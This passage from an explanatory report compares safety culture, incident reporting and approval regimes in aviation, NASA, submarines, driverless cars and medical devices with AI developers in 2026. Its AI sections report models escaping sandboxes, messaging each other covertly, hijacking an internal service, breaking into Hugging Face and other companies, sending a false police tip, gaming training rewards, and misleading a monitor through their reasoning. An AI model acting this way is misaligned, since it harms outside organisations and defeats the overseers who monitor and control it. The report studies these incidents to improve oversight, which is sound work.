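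One reason is that some dangers arise before deployment. Somebody could steal a model, or the methods for making it, before its developer released anything. A company that waits until a model is nearly too dangerous may also be unable to stop in time. Westover adds that the rule could discourage companies from running tests that might reveal bad behaviour. Requiring safety cases earlier, as OpenAI's guidelines do, and counting theft among the hazards can solve part of this.

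Westover's other reason, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. A rule that required such a case would, if strictly applied, block every such model. Westover expects instead that auditors would have to rely on personal judgement, companies would press them to say yes, and dangerous development would continue with the auditors' approval. Better procedures can reduce that pressure, but auditors would still lack the science needed to make a compelling safety case possible.

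Under the 1992 offshore regulations, operators had to satisfy a public authority. AISI places no similar requirement on frontier developers in Britain, and the vetoes in OpenAI's guidelines belong to the company's own executives. Two weeks after those guidelines were published, AISI released *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which it acknowledged that risks now arise during development itself but said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It hoped to help establish good practice that could later form the basis of technical standards.

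## Who can stop the work: safety culture and incidents

OpenAI's guidelines let several senior people stop a training run, but this helps only if somebody notices the danger, tells them and isn't afraid of being wrong. That depends on the organisation's safety culture, the shared habits by which its people notice, report and act on danger. Four practices support these habits: staff have the authority to halt work; they can report problems without fear of punishment; somebody studies near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not; and the people who judge whether a product is safe aren't responsible for delivering it on time.

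### Reporting mistakes and resisting the schedule

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction. It hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

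The FAA then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots would have been reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names from each report, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The FAA gives up the chance to punish some careless pilots and in return learns about dangers that it would otherwise discover only after a crash.

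Good crews also let a junior pilot overrule a captain when safety requires it. Kroll and colleagues point out that, besides permitting objections, the organisation has to agree beforehand that certain objections settle the matter, and accept the short-term loss. Otherwise, people will reopen the argument each time.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme protects such decisions from schedule pressure. The Navy created it in 1963, after the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people on board. Managers responsible for delivering a submarine can't waive its safety requirements on their own. A separate group of engineers has to agree, and another group checks the evidence. Before the programme, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. No certified submarine has sunk since, according to *Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft engineer.

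The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not SUBSAFE certified. The Navy had cut back its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Nobody has established why the submarine sank, so its loss is weak evidence that the programme works, but it shows how soon the Navy made an exception when it was in a hurry.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped past them. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The engineers could disagree but had no power to stop the launch. Managers also expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show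 that it was safe.

Hot gas had already damaged seals on earlier flights. In one case it had burned a third of the way through, and NASA concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, rejected this reasoning in an appendix to its report, because the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all and any damage was a warning that the boosters weren't working as expected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this gradual acceptance of faults the "normalization of deviance".

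Feynman also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a failure rate as high as 12%, so it gave no reason to believe the managers over the engineers. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing two or more was about 39% by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'.

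NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, but it lost Columbia and another seven astronauts in 2003. Its managers had again grown used to a fault, this time foam breaking off and hitting the shuttle during launch.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, which had announced a more fuel-efficient A320 in 2010 that attracted Boeing's customers. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. Boeing therefore had a reason to play down a new software system that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around this system. The MAX crashed twice, killing 346 people in total. Both times, the sensor gave false readings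 and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The FAA once chose the manufacturer's employees who did certification work on its behalf, but by the time of the MAX, Boeing appointed and managed these representatives. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing told the FAA about the test. The representatives knew the aircraft best, but the FAA could not use information they were afraid to pass on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of them said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

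In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because workers were exhausted and defects were increasing. Pierson later testified that when he mentioned military operations that had stopped over smaller concerns, the programme head replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation. Production continued. It is disputed whether faults from the factory contributed to the crashes.

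The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, in October 2018. That December, the agency estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

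A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over Boeing's representatives. In 2024, an expert panel appointed under that law still found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. Even an industry with strict rules and a century of experience can lose the safety habits its rules depend on, and recovering them may take many years.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in

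OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in describes several earlier warnings. On about 26 May, an internal team noticed that AI agents were leaving messages for one another and had reached the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop.

On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, which the agents' activity had made unavailable. They shut the service down that day, repaired the weaknesses they knew of and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The incident leaders did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. Agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

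Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and published an account on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A new alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July its staff connected the two investigations and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

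OpenAI moved quickly in the last stage, taking two days to go from the alarm to publicly admitting that its own models had probably committed a serious break-in. But by then more than three weeks had passed since staff decided that the June alarm didn't require a stop. NASA made a similar mistake with its seals when it treated their unexpected behaviour as a nuisance to manage. The comparison is a little unfair, because NASA had already seen several damaged seals, while OpenAI's staff had no history of such incidents to learn from. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

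OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviour staff must report upwards and who may pause or end the work. It is also building a system that automatically ends a test if on-call staff don't respond. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began a review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and examined about 141,000 test runs. The review found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had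 left the connection open. Anthropic notified those affected on 27 July and published its findings three days later. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed the intrusions.

The search was incomplete because the AI agents it relied on missed some relevant records. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as severe.

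Anthropic also changed its explanation in September. It had first attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted relying too heavily on what the models wrote. Organisations should keep investigating incidents in this way, particularly when, as here, the first explanation is the more comfortable one. Anthropic also reported that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated.

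Other organisations found incidents too. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given it access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

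A less dramatic case took even longer to come to light than the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A simple hazard analysis would probably have identified the danger beforehand, because many web pages contain forms that reach real people.

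| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed first | Time until the developer's public report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, fourth incident (January) | Anthropic, in a second search | 7 to 8 months |
| Claude, first three incidents (from April) | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 4 months |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face (11–13 July) | Hugging Face | 8 to 10 days |
| Claude, false police tip (18 July) | Anthropic | About 12 weeks |
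| OpenAI model reaching an outside chatbot (20 September) | OpenAI's monitoring | Within 6 days |

Airbus needed four weeks to explain why the JetBlue A320 pitched down, but the people on board noticed at once. In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay passed before anybody at the company knew about the incidents. AI developers have better records than most accident investigators, because their systems log what a model did and much of the reasoning it wrote down, but the records were of little use while nobody read them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but in general had automated systems review only a sample afterwards.

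Disclosure also depended on each company's judgement. TechRadar reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that took over a German wiki forum. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training and testing, although some laws now require developers to report serious incidents. Without such a standard, the table can include only incidents that companies chose to publish or that others discovered.

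### When the companies stopped

Anthropic interrupted its work before any of these incidents became public. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model learned to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month because staff were adding exercises faster than they could check them. They flagged more than a tenth of the exercises for problems and restored them only after repairs. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features.

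These decisions were expensive, and nobody outside the company had demanded them. But they did not uncover the tests in which Claude was reaching real systems, one of which took place in the same month as the freeze. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in training longer than they should have.

OpenAI stopped work several times that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company used these near misses to design new tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, it shut down the research model mainly responsible and paused work on models derived from it.

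The two-week training pause that followed covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it ended, many other tasks were still waiting for more secure computers. The company said the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but Astra's release soon afterwards suggests the pause did not keep it out of the market for long.

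The September pause followed the logic of a safety case. OpenAI had assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. During a run on 20 September, a model escaped to an outside chatbot, which disproved the first assumption. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Aviation regulators do the same when they ground every aircraft with a suspect part. OpenAI later reported that the pause lasted until 1 October.

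Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown system should have ended the run but failed, so the model kept running until staff stopped it. A safety engineer would have tested that system before relying on it. OpenAI was right to stop the run, but the company alone decided when it was safe to start again. With the 737 MAX, by contrast, foreign regulators could ground the aircraft even while the FAA hesitated.

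### Why the habits are hard to build

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2023 that safety culture would be especially hard to establish in AI. It requires people to agree on what the dangers are, and AI developers do not. People also pay more attention to risks they meet every day or that could hurt them personally, whereas the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Most safety cultures rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit familiar dangers better than new ones. Many AI developers came from universities, where few researchers worry about the risks of their work, or from start-ups that value speed. Manheim also thought AI companies did not put safety before profit or hire enough people who cared about safety, and that a culture is hard to change once it has formed.

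The events of 2026 weaken some of these arguments. Developers have now seen a model break into another company, and they have begun to turn the experience into routines, such as OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for ruling out a serious alarm. Anthropic tells its testing partners to check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to confirm that each task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out of the environment. Both companies gave up valuable research time to make such changes. Manheim's contrast with airlines, which he said stop everything for a safety problem, also seems too generous to aviation after the 737 MAX.

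His point about who suffers has held up better. Hugging Face, the hacked organisations and the Philadelphia police bore the direct consequences, while the developers mostly suffered embarrassment and delay. Unlike a pilot, who may die in the crash after ignoring a warning, an AI researcher who dismisses an alarm will probably never meet the people affected. It also helped the developers that the incidents were mild. The same routines may not be enough for a danger that causes severe harm without warning.

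Kroll and colleagues add that a company can't simply install a safety culture, because the value of a reporting form or an appointed critic depends on who has power and what the organisation rewards. They cite experiments in which assigning somebody to play devil's advocate did little good when the criticism was insincere or the rest of the group regarded it as a formality. OpenAI's dissent reports carry the same risk, since somebody has to write one for every run, even when they have no doubts about it. Outsiders could learn more from how often these reports stopped or changed a run than from the rule that requires them.

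The dismissal of the three OpenAI safety researchers shows how hard it is to judge a culture from outside. The company rejected their account, accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job.

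A company may have good reasons to protect secrets that researchers reasonably think an investigator needs, and outsiders can't tell who is right without the details. Aviation's reporting system reduces such disputes because pilots know in advance who will receive their reports and what protection they will have. Anthropic has taken a similar approach to METR's investigation of incidents at the company, with an agreement that explicitly permits employees to share confidential information.

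## Driverless cars: both cultures on public roads

The AI incidents of 2026 did little lasting harm to Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police, but a mistake by a driverless car can kill a passer-by. Software companies have tested these cars on public roads for more than a decade and keep changing the driving software while the cars are in use. Regulators have had more time to try their methods on driverless cars than on any general-purpose AI.

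In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls. The states decide which people and automated systems may drive on their roads.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

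| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
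| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

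Uber built in the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The wait gave the software time to check the danger or the employee time to take over, but the software did not alert the employee during that second. If braking within set limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to reduce its severity. By a rough calculation, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 miles an hour to about 20, even if the brakes took a third of a second to respond.

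Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software controlled the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

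That left the employee, who was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause, but traced it to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had a camera pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, formal safety plan or manager responsible only for safety.

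Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Human drivers in America cause about one death every 90 million miles, so this record gave almost no evidence of how likely the cars were to kill somebody.

The car also met the federal rules. According to Uber, every safety system required by federal standards was working. American manufacturers certify their own cars against these standards, but no standard covered the driving software, so self-certification did not address the danger it posed. NHTSA only invited developers to publish safety assessments, which did not need its approval. Arizona required no application to test a car with somebody inside. Its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

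Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. It also created a separate safety department, put a second employee back in each car and let any employee request a halt to testing. The company expected a full safety management system to take four to five years, but it agreed to sell the self-driving unit in December 2020, before that period ended.

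### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

California supervised driverless cars more closely than Arizona did. Companies in California need separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy cars for public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission authorises passenger services. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, had permission to carry paying passengers without a driver.

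On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. But its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a milder response than a frontal one. The car then tried to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after minor collisions, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

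The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the incident for Cruise and its owner, drawing on 88 interviews and about 205,000 documents. The programmer Dan Luu's detailed notes on the firm's report list what Cruise's staff knew hour by hour. An engineer mentioned the dragging in an internal chat at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees soon knew about it. Later that day, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, but the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it.

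Cruise's staff briefed NHTSA and the DMV that morning. They planned to show a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably stopped officials from seeing the car drag the woman, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The video played properly at an afternoon meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, and one of them immediately asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it.

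Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Cruise's first written report, submitted that afternoon, left out the dragging. Its ten-day report left it out too. The company had left that report to a paralegal, and nobody had told the paralegal to add the dragging. Cruise finally described it in its 30-day report.

By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) listed unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. According to The Drive, the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*, recalled 950 cars to update their software. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi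 business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel did not find enough evidence that employees had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and managers preoccupied with proving that the human driver had caused the crash. Cruise later admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence an investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The law firm's milder conclusion deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators.

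The permit was the most powerful tool in this case. The DMV stopped the service 22 days after the crash without waiting for a court, and still let Cruise test with a human driver. It had already asked the company to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, according to InsideEVs. But a staged system works only if officials check the evidence before each expansion. San Francisco had asked the Public Utilities Commission to impose safety requirements before it allowed more driverless cars, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

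Cruise was not candid under the reporting order either. But the order required a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash, so the company's omission created a false record that prosecutors could use.

Luu thinks the conduct that Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal for technology companies, and probably more open than that of most large ones. A former self-driving executive told him that internet companies handle incidents well because they get constant practice with small ones, while a company that can hide small incidents is unprepared for a large one.

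### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

Before releasing a new version, Waymo tests the vehicle, its driving behaviour and how the company operates it against acceptance criteria. Waymo sets these criteria and decides whether a version has met them. It presents the results in a safety case whose main claim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". In simulations, it also compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. In one study, Waymo recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

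After release, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table gives approximate numbers calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
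| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The ranges account for chance in Waymo's numbers but not for uncertainty in the human rates. Waymo had only three serious crashes, so a few more would change the result noticeably, though it would still be far ahead. It also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Its advantage was greatest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It had about half as many rear-end collisions as expected.

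Waymo did this analysis itself. It took its crash data from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and the human crash rates from police and mileage records. Its researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data. The main dispute is therefore whether the human baseline is fair.

Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers because it assumes that people do not report 32% of crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The company also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, because the danger varies widely by location. The adjusted human injury rate in San Francisco, for example, is nearly three times the rate in Los Angeles. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, and the comparison leaves out motorways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on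 urban roads it has already mapped.

A harder objection is that the average human driver sets a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Many people also drive older cars with fewer safety features. In Waymo's work with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, almost the same as the 92% reduction compared with all drivers. The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is harder to estimate because nobody has a good figure for how far they drive. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo would have 64% fewer than they do, compared with 82% fewer than the average driver.

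Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it matches human drivers. The company says it still has too few miles to compare deaths meaningfully, and it does not report deaths separately. Its totals also combine many versions of the software. According to Quartz, the cars had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, so they drove up to 50 million in the next three months. That pace helps in measuring the newest versions, but a dangerous change could still go unnoticed among years of good results.

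This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, or about how safe the cars are on motorways, in snow or after the next software update.

### School buses and recalls by software update

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Austin's schools recorded 19 such violations and Atlanta's recorded six.

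*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Waymo told NHTSA it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, then filed a formal recall on 10 December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) puts the recall at 3,067 vehicles. The company had therefore finished the repair three weeks before it filed the recall, and no owner had to visit a garage.

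On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update. The update may still have helped, because Waymo drove many more miles afterwards and more people were watching for violations. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

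Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed this problem. A car that passes a bus without hitting anybody is a near miss, and neither the company's comparison nor the federal reporting order is designed to count near misses. The school districts noticed because they were looking for vehicles that passed their buses. A recall by update can put new software in every car within days, but somebody still has to check that it works. NHTSA started that check almost a year after the repair.

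Tesla's recalls raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In December 2023 the company recalled about 2 million cars with a software update meant to keep drivers attentive while they use Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. NHTSA questioned the remedy four months later because crashes had continued. In October 2024 the agency began investigating Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after drivers reported that the software had run red lights or steered into the wrong lane.

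Tesla requires drivers to supervise this software, so regulators treat it as driver assistance rather than a driverless system. A human driver can prevent some crashes, as Uber hoped its employee would, but people tend to stop paying attention when a machine usually drives well. Outsiders also know less about Tesla's record than about Waymo's. The reporting order doesn't require companies to disclose how far their cars have driven, and Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had submitted some reports months late. Tesla said the delays were due to a data collection problem that it had since fixed.

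### UL 4600 and the British law

NHTSA's recalls and crash reports mostly deal with problems after cars are on the road. In 2020 the American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products meant to improve safety work before release. It requires developers to write a safety case, have an independent assessor check it, and keep measuring after release whether its assumptions hold. It also contains long lists of hazards to consider.

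UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and is voluntary in the United States. It is useful because it makes omissions harder to overlook. A developer who followed it would probably have had to explain what the car does when it cannot locate an injured pedestrian, which Cruise's software got wrong. But its lists can't contain every danger, and a safety case can rest on a bad assumption about a listed danger.

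Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, makes more of this compulsory. The government must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer overall. A vehicle needs authorisation before it may legally drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is then generally not liable for the car's driving. In Arizona, by contrast, prosecutors charged Uber's employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber.

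The Act also makes it a crime to withhold important safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be personally liable. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, much as the NTSB does. As written, these provisions address nearly everything that went wrong at Cruise. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, so there is no record comparable to California's.

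The British benchmark is stricter than Waymo's because it excludes the worst drivers, but it is harder to measure without mileage figures for careful drivers. Regulators will probably have to combine crash rates with simulations and expert judgement, and companies will have some room to dispute the result.

### What general-purpose AI can borrow

Waymo's record supports the AI developers' argument that a company can release a system in stages and learn from real use. But Waymo opened its driverless service to the public eleven years after starting the project and then expanded a few cities at a time, which is slower than any frontier developer moves. A car also has the bounded task of reaching a destination without hitting anything or breaking traffic laws. Waymo can keep its cars on streets it has mapped, whereas the developer of a general chatbot can't restrict people to questions it has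 already tested.

Road crashes are also fairly easy to count. They leave injured people, damaged cars and police reports, and dividing their number by a fleet's mileage gives a crash rate. Bad medical advice from a chatbot or a break-in by a model can go unnoticed. Even Anthropic's review of its test runs does not provide an equivalent rate, because the review was incomplete and the tests did not represent ordinary use.

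General-purpose AI models have no obvious human baseline either. A company could compare a coding assistant with programmers, or a medical chatbot with doctors answering the same questions, but it could not do this for a system that millions of people use for thousands of purposes, or for abilities that no human has. Even a good average safety record could mislead, because a car crash usually kills a few people at most, while a single misuse of an AI model might kill thousands.

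The administrative tools depend less on these conditions. A regulator could require AI developers to report serious incidents on a fixed form, which would at least provide the clear standard that OpenAI said was lacking. It could also require usage figures for each model, so that outsiders can calculate incident rates. It could use permits to stop one kind of use, such as unsupervised agents with internet access, while others continue. When a developer repairs a fault by retraining a model or adding a filter, someone outside the company could check whether the fault is gone, as NHTSA is now doing with Waymo's school-bus update.

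## Medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants: approving software that changes

Waymo decides for itself when a new version of its driving software is ready, but the maker of an AI medical device in the United States has much less freedom. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The maker generally has to submit another application for a significant change. This approach works better for an artificial hip than for machine-learning software, which makers improve by retraining it on new examples.

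Manufacturers therefore usually lock a model once FDA has authorised it. But a locked model can still get worse, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat different patients. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, FDA's database of adverse events does not capture a gradual decline because that is not a reportable event. A manufacturer may thus be slow to notice that a model needs retraining, and then has to wait for permission to do it.

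### Approving a change in advance

In 2019 FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, which describes how a device's software may change. Once FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and FDA reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan is generally selling an illegal product, and FDA can go to court to have the product seized.

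The plan starts by listing the modifications the manufacturer intends to make. FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might propose to make the software more accurate by retraining it, to accept images from more types of scanner, or to improve results for a group of patients for whom data had been scarce. The plan must also state how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether people or software will install the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider devices that update themselves, but warns that they are more complex to assess.

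A modification protocol then explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will learn about the update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from other hospitals. If a new version misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out.

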